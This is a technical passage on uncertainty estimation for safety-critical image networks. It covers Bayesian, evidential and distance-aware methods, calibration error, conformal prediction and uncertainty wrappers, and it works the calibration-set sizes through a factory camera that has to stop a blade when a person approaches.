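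A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The developer chooses a prior distribution, the training data D turn it into a posterior, and the prediction averages over every possible set of weights w:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. A common approximation gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to learn. At run time, the software draws S sets of weights and runs the network once with each, so the computing time and randomness are similar to those of dropout. The approximation treats the weights as independent and again stays close to one solution. Slower methods sample the posterior more faithfully, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite experiments from 2021 in which the faster approximations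 often differed substantially from a reference produced by such a method.

Last-layer methods apply the same idea to a small part of the network. The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights w* and assumes

p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹)

where N is a bell curve and H (here a matrix, not the entropy) describes how sharply the training loss, including the prior's contribution, curves around w*. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data have pinned that weight down and its uncertainty is small. A developer can add this to the last layer of an existing network without retraining it. The software can then sample the last layer or use an approximate formula, which needs only one pass and gives repeatable answers.

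Modelling uncertainty only in the last layer's weights relies on a strong assumption that all the earlier layers preserve the relevant differences between inputs. If they map a wheelchair user and a trolley to the same internal values, the uncertainty estimate will be the same for both.

### Distance-aware networks

Distance-aware methods need only one pass. They estimate how far an image's internal values, or features, lie from those of the training images, which works only if the network preserves distances reasonably well. An ordinary network might give a fogged image the same features as an empty floor. Developers therefore limit how far each layer can stretch its input, a technique with the name spectral normalisation. Together with connections that let data skip layers, it is meant to ensure that

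a × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b × d(x, x′)

where f gives the features, d is the distance between two inputs, and a and b are positive constants. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) then fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class and reports

u(x) = −log Σ_k π_k N(f(x); μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the share of class k in the training data, and μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and spread of its features. A high value means that few training images had similar features. Another method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

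An input's distance from the training data doesn't determine whether the model's prediction is wrong. The grey shape at dusk may have familiar features and still be ambiguous, so DDU also reports the entropy of the ordinary softmax scores. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2022 study that found such estimates sensitive to the network's design and training. It also isn't obvious how to define distance for images, since a picture of a worker in a new uniform may differ from the training pictures in only a few hundred pixels.

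### Evidential networks and the dispute about evidence

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. If α_k is 1 plus the evidence for class k, A is the sum of all α_k, and K is the number of classes, then

probability of class k = α_k / A, and lack of evidence = K / A

With no evidence for "person" or "clear", both values of α are 1, the probabilities are 0.5 each, and the lack of evidence is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the lack of evidence is only 0.02. A single repeatable pass thus seems able to distinguish missing evidence from evenly balanced evidence, which an ensemble needs several networks to do.

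The doubt is whether the amount of evidence means anything. A training label says what a picture shows, but nobody can supply a label for how much evidence the network ought to have. The effect is visible in a common training loss, the expected squared error:

loss = Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (A + 1)]

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term depends only on the probabilities. The second shrinks as A grows, so the network can always lower this loss by outputting more evidence for the same probabilities, however little the data support it. A separate penalty discourages unsupported evidence, and the developer chooses its weight. The reported evidence therefore depends partly on this weight, which Hofman and colleagues set to a final value of 1.0 for one set of images and 0.01 for another.

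In reply, proponents point mainly to two types of network. Prior networks are trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs so that they output little evidence for them. Posterior networks calculate the evidence from a density over the features, so an image unlike any training image gets almost none. Gillis and Trappenberg accept that both remove the overconfidence on distant inputs, although prior networks depend on whether the chosen examples resemble the inputs encountered in service. The results of Hofman and colleagues suggest that posterior networks do not remove it.

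### How well the scores find errors

Hofman and colleagues tested error detection by rejecting the images to which each method assigned the highest uncertainty. They increased the share of rejected images in steps from none to nearly all, measured accuracy on the remaining images at each step, and averaged the results. If a method ranked images at random, this average would equal its accuracy on the full set. They used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and repeated each test three times.

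| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.994 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.991 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.987 |
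| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.989 |

On ImageNet, the deep ensemble's average error on the accepted images was 6.5 per cent, about a ninth lower than the ordinary network's 7.3 per cent. Training the ensemble took roughly 25 hours instead of three. On CIFAR-10, the error fell by more than half, from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent. Part of each gain comes from better predictions rather than better detection of likely errors, because averaging several networks usually also improves accuracy.

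These scores can't be converted into m, because they average over all rejection rates, including those at which a machine would hardly ever run, and give the same weight to confusing two breeds of dog as to missing a person. Even so, the size of the improvement in the table gives no reason to expect that changing the method would come close to what the busy machine in the earlier example needed, which was a monitor that accepted no more than one in 10,000 of the network's misses.

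DDU has no measure of total uncertainty, so Hofman and colleagues ranked its images by softmax entropy. Its good result in the table is therefore not evidence that feature density finds errors. Temperature scaling lowered the score on ImageNet without changing the network's labels, so with 1,000 classes it must have put the images in a worse order.

SNGP did worse than the ordinary network on both sets, although Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as matching a deep ensemble in calibration and in recognising unfamiliar inputs. The tasks differ, but the training may also explain part of the discrepancy. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from a trained network and trained it for 20 more rounds, which probably favours methods that don't change the network's design.

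The same excuse could apply to the evidential methods, but it doesn't explain all their results. The two evidential methods in the table also fell below the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where every network was trained from scratch, and they did worse at recognising unfamiliar images on both datasets. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark and a 2022 critique of evidential learning, so a replication by proponents would be useful. Until there is one, an assessor has good reason to ask for evidence from the actual application before accepting an evidential score.

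Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at every task. They recommend deep ensembles for good all-round performance, and DDU when only one network can be used.

### Why a good calibration score can hide dangerous errors

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort N outputs into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

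where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. A score of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. The result depends on how the engineers choose the bins, so many studies add the negative log-likelihood or the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, both of which also reward informative predictions.

Bench and colleagues used the ECE to compare methods that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 25-second wrist recordings. Nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. For some networks, they also applied isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed at similar scores in a calibration set and never reverses the order of two scores. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two network designs. The last column is the share of fibrillation recordings that the network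 classified correctly.

| Method | ECE | Fibrillation recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 67% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.076 | 54% |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.081 | 54% |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 54% |
| Deep ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.062 | 37% |
| Dropout with isotonic regression | 0.048 | 36% |

The method with the best average calibration missed 64 per cent of the fibrillation recordings, while the one with the worst missed 33 per cent. Isotonic regression barely affected how well the scores separated the two groups, but it lowered the scores, so fewer recordings reached the threshold for a diagnosis. A developer could recover many of the missed cases by lowering the threshold. However, the ECE improved as the misses increased, so a developer could not tell from it that the threshold needed changing.

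Bench and colleagues make a similar point by calculating the ECE separately for people with and without fibrillation. For dropout with isotonic regression, it rises from 0.048 overall to 0.338 and 0.229. These figures are hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated network would do badly on this measure. Among recordings that all show fibrillation, every answer of "no fibrillation" is wrong, whatever its confidence. The miss rate is better evidence, but it is also limited, because the 15,377 test recordings came from only 24 people, five of them without fibrillation.

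Rare errors have little effect on the ECE because it weights each bin by the number of predictions in it. Suppose the camera's network is perfectly calibrated except on 100 of 100,000 images. These 100 show people in hooded coats, and the network labels them "clear" with a confidence of 0.99. If they fall in a bin of their own, they add 100/100,000 × 0.99, or about 0.001, to the ECE. That is about a fiftieth of the best score in the table, too small to notice. But these are the errors that matter, because a monitor that uses confidence accepts them first.

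Checking high confidence scores more finely takes as much testing as measuring the error rate directly. For example, confirming a score of 0.999999 would take about 3 million outputs with that score, all of them correct.

Good average calibration is also weak evidence that the probabilities for a single image are accurate. Hofman and colleagues compared an ensemble's probabilities with annotators' votes on individual microscope pictures of mouse bone, each labelled by about 15 people on average. The ensemble put an average of about 22 percentage points of probability on the wrong classes, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

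### Calibration when the data change

The classic experiment on this subject is a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which measured accuracy and calibration on increasingly distorted images. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles degraded most gracefully, dropout generally did worse, and networks with good calibration on ordinary images could be confidently wrong on distorted ones. The networks in that study are now old, so its ranking shouldn't decide which method to use today. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues can't replace that ranking because it doesn't compare calibration error on shifted data.

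Bench and colleagues provide newer evidence on a smaller change, the use of a network on new people. Their networks estimated blood pressure from ten-second pulse recordings and gave a range that should contain the true value 68.3 per cent of the time. They compared a version of the task in which the same patients appeared in the training, calibration and test data with one in which each set had different patients. The figures below are for systolic pressure, using an ensemble of the larger network design.

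| | Same patients | Different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before recalibration | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Coverage after temperature scaling | 70.4% | 63.5% |
| Error in predicted error size, before | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Error in predicted error size, after | 8.2% | 10.7% |

With the same patients, the ranges were too wide and recalibration improved them. The ranges for different patients were already right, and recalibration made them too narrow. Isotonic regression had almost the same effect. Bench and colleagues suspect that the 45 people in the calibration set were not similar enough to the 144 in the test set, and they draw no firm conclusions about which method is best in this situation.

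The correction became an error in a different group of surgical patients, even though no lens had fogged and no sensor had changed. For the camera, the equivalent would be calibrating on recordings from one factory and installing the system in another. Somebody would then have to check the supplier's calibration again on labelled images from the new site.

The ensemble's results before recalibration also show that a model can have good coverage and still make poor estimates. Its ranges for new patients contained the true value almost exactly as often as they should, but its estimates were off by 12.3 mmHg on average. Always guessing the median of the training data would have been off by 14.9 mmHg.

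### What an assessor would ask of each method

An assessor would want to know whether a method provides an upper bound on error, whether it gives the same answer every time, and whether it fails independently of the network. No method in the six families provides such a bound. Methods that do, such as conformal prediction, usually take a score from one of these families as input.

The range of an ensemble's predictions is not a reliable bound on the true probability. If ten networks give probabilities between 0.01 and 0.04 that a person is present, the true probability may still be higher than 0.04. Hofman and colleagues tested this kind of range against the annotators' votes. On the pictures of mouse bone, the range enclosed the annotators' figures for all classes in only about 3 per cent of cases. On a set of artificial images, it did so in about 30 per cent. The test is strict, because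 unanimous annotators give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which a network's range rarely reaches, but a range that misses this often still cannot support a safety claim.

| Method | Run-time cost | Same answer every time? | What the estimate shares with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature scaling | Almost none | Yes | All layers and data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | S passes | Only with fixed selections | All weights and data |
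| Deep ensemble | M networks | Yes | Data, and usually the design |
| Bayesian neural network | S passes | Only with fixed samples | Data, design and one region of solutions |
| Last-layer approximation | About one pass | Yes with a formula, no with sampling | All earlier layers and data |
| Distance-aware network | About one pass | Yes, unless it samples | Features and data |
| Evidential network | One pass | Yes | All layers and data |

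Repeatability matters because an assessor who replays a failed test expects to see the failure again. It is the easiest of the three properties to obtain, since a developer can fix the samples or choose a method that needs none. But a repeatable estimate can still be poor, since an evidential network that outputs far too much evidence for the hooded coat will do so every time.

Independence is much harder to achieve. Deep ensembles come closest because each member has its own weights, but all members usually learn from the same labelled images. In the ImageNet test of Hofman and colleagues, all ten members started from the same trained network and differed only through randomness in later training. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2025 analysis of ensembles of large models, in which nominally independent members can behave like far fewer independent ones.

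Suppose a monitor rejects an output whenever the members of an ensemble disagree, and all members confidently share half of the network's misses. The monitor then accepts at least those misses, so m is at least 0.5, regardless of the threshold or how many members the developer adds. Training the members on pictures from different sites or sensors may reduce the proportion of shared misses, but measuring the reduction requires a test on the network's misses.

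## What do conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers guarantee?

Conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers give an upper limit on how often a network is wrong, which the six families of methods can't. The limit is calculated from labelled cases and is valid however good or bad the network is. Conformal prediction widens the output until it contains the right answer often enough. An uncertainty wrapper leaves the output unchanged and attaches an upper bound on the error rate in the current conditions. Both limits apply to a population of situations rather than a single image, and both assume that conditions in service match those in the labelled cases. Neither method avoids the need for extensive testing, because establishing a limit of one miss in a million at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million labelled approaches.

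### The split conformal algorithm

Most engineers use the split version of conformal prediction. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*, set it out for networks that find landmarks in medical images, but the steps are the same for any model:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part of n cases, and train the network on the training part only.
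2. For each calibration case, calculate a score s(x, y) that is high when the true answer y fits badly with the network's output for the input x.
3. Sort the scores from largest to smallest and take the one at position j = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. This score is the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, output every answer whose score is no higher than q, so that C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

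The coverage theorem states that the set contains the true answer with probability

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The form of the set depends on the score. For a model that predicts a number, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the gap between the predicted and true values. If the threshold is 0.4 metres and a network predicts a distance of 2.5 metres, the output is "between 2.1 and 2.9 metres". For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the network's probability for a label. With a threshold of 0.98, an image with probabilities of 0.95 for "clear" and 0.05 for "person" gets both labels, because their scores, 0.05 and 0.95, are below the threshold.

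The theorem assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The set leaves out the true answer only if the new score is among the j largest, which happens with probability at most j/(n + 1) ≤ α. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so even a network that outputs random numbers gets the same guarantee, though its sets are too wide to be useful.

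Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the example of drawing a marble from an urn and putting back two of the same colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next, yet red, red, blue is as likely as blue, red, red. Successive images of one approach aren't exchangeable, so the camera's designers need one score for each approach. The score could be 1 minus the highest probability of "person" that the network gave while the machine could still stop in time.

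### Coverage and missed people

Coverage, like calibration, is averaged over all scenes, including empty ones, so 99.9 per cent coverage does not imply a PFD of 0.001. If one calibration case in 100 shows a person, all the permitted errors could involve people, and the network could miss one person in ten while still achieving 99.9 per cent coverage.

Calibrating only on approaches by people solves this problem, because α then limits the share of those approaches in which the prediction set leaves out "person". If the machine stops whenever the set contains "person", that share is the miss rate per approach, which is what the safety function needs from the network.

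Coverage is also an average over all cases, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher than the overall rate. Suppose a monitor accepts only sets that contain a single label, and these make up a tenth of all cases. With 99.9 per cent coverage overall, all the errors could fall in that tenth, so one accepted answer in 100 could be wrong. For distances, an interval that puts a person too near stops the machine early, but one that puts the person too far away lets the blade turn. A score that counts only overestimates of distance would limit the dangerous error directly.

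Even the miss rate for people is an average over all kinds of approach, so a low rate in daylight can hide a much higher one at dusk. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this average with a stronger requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α for each individual input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

For arbitrary data, no method can guarantee a chosen coverage rate for each individual image without making its prediction sets uselessly large. Roughly speaking, this is because the same image never occurs twice, so nobody can count how often the network gets it right. Designers can calibrate separately for daylight and dusk to get a guarantee for each, but each condition then needs its own full set of calibration cases.

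### The number of calibration cases

For a permitted miss rate of 0.001, the position j is zero if the calibration set has fewer than 999 cases. No score can then serve as the threshold, and only the set containing every possible answer has a guarantee, so the camera would stop the machine all the time.

With exactly 999 cases, the threshold is the largest score, and the theorem puts the average miss rate at 0.001. However, that is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and the team has only one. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the standard guarantee controls only the mean, and a bad calibration set can leave coverage well below the nominal level. For a given calibration set, the true miss rate M follows a beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. The chance that it exceeds the limit is

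P(M > α) = Σ_{i=0}^{j−1} C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. For n = 999 and j = 1, the sum has one term, 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.37. A team that has followed every step correctly therefore has a 37 per cent chance of a camera whose true coverage is below 99.9 per cent.

In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) worked out how coverage varies over a limited batch of future cases. For example, after 999 calibration approaches, the chance of at least one miss in the next 999 is exactly one half, because the highest of all 1,998 scores is equally likely to be in either group.

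Under the standard rule, collecting more data doesn't remove the risk that the miss rate exceeds the limit. With 2,995 cases, the rule picks the second-largest score, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 20 per cent. With 99,999 cases, the chance is 49 per cent, but the excess is typically smaller. The miss rate then has a standard deviation of 0.0001 around its mean of 0.001, so it is seldom much above 0.0012.

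A team that needs a firm limit needs a stricter threshold than the standard one. If it uses the largest score from 2,995 cases, the chance of exceeding 0.001 falls to 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or 5 per cent. Using the second-largest score takes about 4,740 cases for the same 5 per cent chance. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the beta distribution in this way to find how large a calibration set must be for a chosen confidence. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes a guarantee for the coverage of a single predictor, aimed at safety-critical uses. The idea is older than conformal prediction, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) relates it to the tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks.

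| Calibration cases needed, by permitted miss rate | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| For any useful set (37% chance of exceeding the limit) | 999 | 999,999 |
| For a 5% chance, with the largest score as threshold | 2,995 | 2,995,731 |
| For a 1% chance, with the largest score as threshold | 4,603 | 4,605,168 |

At ten approaches an hour, one miss in a million corresponds to the upper limit of SIL 1, so the right-hand column shows what the busy machine needs to reach the lowest level.

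A failure-free test also needs 2,995 cases for the same limit, because a threshold at the largest score means that the calibration set contains no misses. A weak network would probably fail an ordinary test, but conformal calibration moves the threshold until the network passes, and the weakness then causes needless stops. If the network gave one person in a hooded coat a probability of only 0.0001, the machine will stop for any scene given a probability of at least 0.0001.

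A single wrong label can have the same effect. Suppose somebody labelled an empty scene "person" and the network correctly gave "person" a probability of 0.00001. If the threshold is the largest score, that label alone could make the camera unusable. The team would have a strong incentive to find a reason to exclude the case, but removing inconvenient cases after seeing their scores invalidates the guarantee.

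### Variants for graded losses and changing data

Not every error is equally bad. Conformal risk control replaces the miss with a loss L between 0 and some maximum B, such as the share of a person's outline that the network overlooked. The developer picks a setting λ, where higher values mean more caution, and the loss must never rise as λ rises. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

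The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, again assuming exchangeability. If the loss is 1 for a missed person and 0 otherwise, α = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration cases. If missing a person within a metre of the blade counts ten times as much, the maximum loss B is 10 and the minimum rises to 9,999 cases. At run time, the software needs only the stored setting. The limit still holds only on average over calibration sets, though related methods give limits that hold with a chosen confidence.

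*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes extensions for distribution shift and time series. Weighted conformal prediction handles a known change in the mix of inputs. It weights each calibration score in proportion to w(x), which measures how much more common inputs like x are in service than in calibration. It also weights the new input, whose unknown score it treats as infinite. If the new input accounts for more than α of the total weight, the prediction set contains every possible answer.

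This can happen easily when α is small. Suppose 60 of 2,995 calibration approaches (2 per cent) involved a hooded coat, and in winter half of all approaches do. Each approach with a hooded coat then has a weight of 25, and every other approach has a weight of about 0.5. One new approach with a hooded coat makes up 0.8 per cent of the total weight, eight times the permitted 0.1 per cent, so the machine stops for every hooded coat. Avoiding this would take about 25,000 calibration approaches with the same mix.

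At run time, the software has to estimate the weight w(x) for every input and recalculate the threshold. The weights usually come from a second learned model, which developers train to tell calibration images from unlabelled images taken at the new site. The guarantee assumes that these weights are correct, and that the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer for any given image has not. Images showing a kind of coat that never appeared in calibration have no valid weight.

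Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't try to model the change. It adjusts the working miss rate after each case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches α however the data change, so the guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. But a long-run guarantee is of little help to the person at the blade.

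With α = 0.001 and γ = 0.005, one miss pushes α_t below zero, and the machine then stops for everything during roughly the next 800 approaches. After T approaches, the known bound on the difference between the running average and α is about 200/T, so it guarantees a difference below 0.001 only after some 200,000 approaches, or more than two years at ten an hour. The method also needs the true answer after each output at run time, which would require something other than the camera, such as a light barrier, to detect the person. The correction always comes after the miss. The method suits a forecast of electricity demand, where the true value arrives an hour later and no single error injures anyone.

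### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the error rate of the network's single answer instead of replacing it with a set of possible answers. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method, using traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and accounts for errors from model fit, data quality and scope.

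Model fit is how well the network performs in general, which ordinary testing measures. Data quality covers conditions that make a particular input harder, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope is whether the network is being used where its developers intended. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper measures each condition at run time. It might detect rain with a sensor or a separate image-recognition network, and check scope by comparing satellite coordinates with the permitted area.

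A decision tree then groups situations in which the network makes errors at similar rates. For the camera, the tree might split first on whether the light is below a certain level, then on whether the lens is dirty, and then on how far away the person is. Each path ends in a group, or leaf. Developers grow the tree on one set of data and calculate each leaf's error rate on another, which must be representative of the intended use. An expert can read the finished tree and object if, say, fog doesn't raise the estimated error rate.

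For each leaf, the wrapper reports an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. If the network made no errors in a leaf, the bound follows from the formula for a test without failures. A bound of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence then requires 4,603 independent cases in that leaf, all correct. With one error, the bound rises to 0.0014, and getting it back to 0.001 requires about 6,640 cases in total. The figure of 4,603 also appears in the table for conformal prediction because both calculations use the binomial distribution. A bound of one in a million requires about 4.6 million error-free cases in each leaf.

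Each leaf needs its own cases, so twenty leaves with a bound of 0.001 need 92,060 error-free cases in total, and cases from rare conditions such as fog take longest to collect. The 99 per cent confidence also applies to each leaf separately. If 20 independent leaves each have a true error rate of exactly 0.001, the chance that at least one bound is too low is 18 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of all 20 at once, the team could raise the confidence for each leaf to 99.95 per cent, which takes 7,598 cases per leaf.

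Scope enters as a separate probability. The developers can't collect representative samples of everything outside the intended use, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes a worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. The combined estimate is therefore

u_total = 1 − (1 − u_scope)(1 − u_leaf)

If the leaf has a bound of 0.001 and there is a 2 per cent chance that the system is outside its scope, the total is about 0.021, almost all of it from the scope term. Reaching a total of 0.001 requires being at least 99.9 per cent sure that the system is within its scope.

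For a safety function, the developers also have to decide which error the wrapper counts. It is usually any wrong output, and that error rate can be low when most scenes are empty, even if the component misses many of the people who do appear. Counting misses among people in each leaf bounds the miss rate, but then all 4,603 cases must be approaches by a person.

The tree makes the estimate easy to explain but coarse. Every output in a leaf gets the same uncertainty, so the detection of a worker in a hooded coat gets the same low value as any other detection made in good light with a clean lens. As a monitor, the wrapper can reject outputs in difficult conditions, but it can't flag an unusual person in easy ones. But a light or rain sensor doesn't use the network's weights, so it avoids one of the shared causes of failure that affect an ensemble.

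Gerber and colleagues were concerned that estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves, where a pedestrian at 14.9 metres might get a very different estimate from one at 15.1. They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian images. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising by the Brier score, but all five alternatives were harder to interpret and took more computation. The jumps aren't statistical errors, because each bound still holds for its leaf. An assessor would probably find a bound for a clearly defined group more useful than a smooth curve.

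### The 2023 comparison and newer tests

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches with each other and with a conventional uncertainty estimate from inside the model. The wrapper was the most reliable for the uncertainty of a single answer, though the paper notes that conformal prediction isn't meant for that task. For prediction sets, a combination of the two did best. Its sets adapted better to the difficulty of the input, and their coverage varied less between kinds of input, as one would expect, since the wrapper uses information about conditions that a single conformal threshold ignores. The wrapper's own developers, at the Fraunhofer software-engineering institute, ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful.

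Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a version of the wrapper for image sequences on a network that misread 7.9 per cent of traffic-sign images. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far cut this to 5.6 per cent. The extended wrapper also used how far the earlier answers agreed, and at 99.9 per cent confidence it gave 65.9 per cent of cases a bound of 0.0072. This was its lowest bound, still about seven times the 0.001 in the worked examples.

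Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as if the errors were independent. The result was badly overconfident, because fog or a dirty lens affects the whole sequence. The same dependence is a reason to doubt their own bound. Their calibration data came from 392 recorded sequences, each showing one sign. Simulated weather turned each sequence into 28 versions, and ten images from each version give almost 110,000 images. If only the original sequences counted as independent, the bound could be no lower than 1.7 per cent, even if none of the 392 contained an error. The simulated weather does add information, so the defensible figure probably lies between their bound and 1.7 per cent.

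The problem is clearer in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which applied wrappers to small networks that identify types of blood cell. The wrappers were calibrated on 2.3 million cells at 99 per cent confidence, but the cells came from only 33 donors. The range for the share of each cell type included the true value for most of the 34 test donors, but was too narrow for some. For one donor whose range was too narrow, the network had misclassified a group of cells that the wrapper only partly flagged. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that dependence between cells from the same donor was the cause, and say that collecting independent cells would take an unrealistic number of blood samples. If whole donors were the independent unit, 33 donors without an error would support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 13 per cent at the same confidence.

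For another donor, the wrapper marked a group of cells as highly uncertain even though the network's predictions were correct and the manual labels were wrong.

### What happens when conditions change

A conformal threshold stays the same when operating conditions change. If a share δ of approaches is of a kind absent from the calibration data, and the network misses all of them, the miss rate rises from α to nearly α + δ. The output would not reveal this, because the prediction sets would look the same as before.

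The lower the permitted miss rate, the smaller the change in conditions that can break the guarantee. At one miss in a million, a new kind of approach that occurs once in 100,000 times could make the rate eleven times as high. A team that claims such a rate therefore has to know how often each kind of approach occurs at its site to within a few in a million, which no survey of a working factory could establish. A larger calibration set drawn from the old conditions doesn't remove this limit.

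*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this weakness to the fact that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, so it may lose its coverage under a shift without an extension that handles epistemic uncertainty. The score can help a little. If the score comes from an ensemble whose members disagree about fogged images, the prediction sets for those images will tend to grow, but the theorem doesn't determine by how much.

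Separate guarantees for each group remain valid when only the mix of known conditions changes. Suppose a wrapper has a bound of 0.0005 in daylight and 0.002 at dusk. If the share of approaches at dusk rises from 10 to 60 per cent in winter, the overall bound rises from 0.00065 to 0.0014, but both separate bounds still hold, and the monitor can stop the machine at dusk if 0.002 is too high. A single conformal threshold calibrated in summer would lose its guarantee. The wrapper's bounds fail when the change happens inside a leaf, such as a new uniform that no sensor records, or when a faulty light sensor sends dusk images to the daylight leaf.

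*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) applies the same principle to systems that lose a sensor. A threshold calibrated with the camera, lidar and thermal sensor all working has no guarantee once the lidar fails, so the method calibrates a separate threshold for each combination of working sensors. It met its target coverage for every combination on one artificial and three real datasets. Three sensors have seven combinations, which would require at least 6,993 calibration cases at a miss rate of 0.001. Developers can create many of these by deleting a sensor's data from complete recordings. But the system has to detect which sensors are working. A fogged camera still delivers images, so the system would treat it as working and apply the threshold for a clear camera.

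The wrapper's scope model is meant for such cases, but it checks only the factors that its designers listed. For example, a check on coordinates can detect that someone has moved the camera to another factory, but not that the staff have new coats. As an alternative to fixed limits, Groß and colleagues mention measuring how similar each input is to the development data. Neither their experiment nor the one on blood cells included a working scope model, because all the data came from within the intended use. The guarantee for unfamiliar inputs depends on the scope model, so these experiments did not test that guarantee.

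## How reliably can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs work well when the inputs differ greatly from the training data, as when a traffic-sign reader receives pictures of house numbers, but they are much less reliable when the difference is small. In a study of traffic signs in artificial fog and frost, the detectors accepted 11 to 21 per cent of the image batches they should have rejected. Such figures apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar input tested. Designers can make the task easier by specifying where and when a system may operate and checking those limits with conventional sensors.

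Every statistical claim about a network depends on this ability. A test without failures, a calibration check, a conformal threshold and a wrapper's bound all describe only inputs like those in the labelled data. In the worst case, the network gets every other input wrong. If a share p of the inputs in service is of some other kind, and a detector accepts a share b of them, then

error rate ≤ error rate on familiar inputs + p × b

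Suppose one approach in 100 is unfamiliar and the detector accepts one in ten of those. The second term is then 0.001, which is a thousand times the busy machine's SIL 1 limit of one miss in a million. Better performance on familiar inputs doesn't reduce that term.

### Output scores and feature distances

The simplest detectors use the network's own output. The developer chooses a score that tends to be high for familiar images, calculates it for familiar images held back from training, and sets a threshold that most of them pass. In service, the software rejects any image with a lower score. The score can be the highest softmax probability. Another common choice is the energy score,

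E(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where z_k are the logits and T is a temperature. At T = 1, logits of 4 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 0.98 and an energy score of 4.02. Logits of 14 and 10 give the same confidence but an energy score of 14.02. Softmax keeps only the difference between the logits, while the energy score also keeps their overall size, which is often smaller for unfamiliar images.

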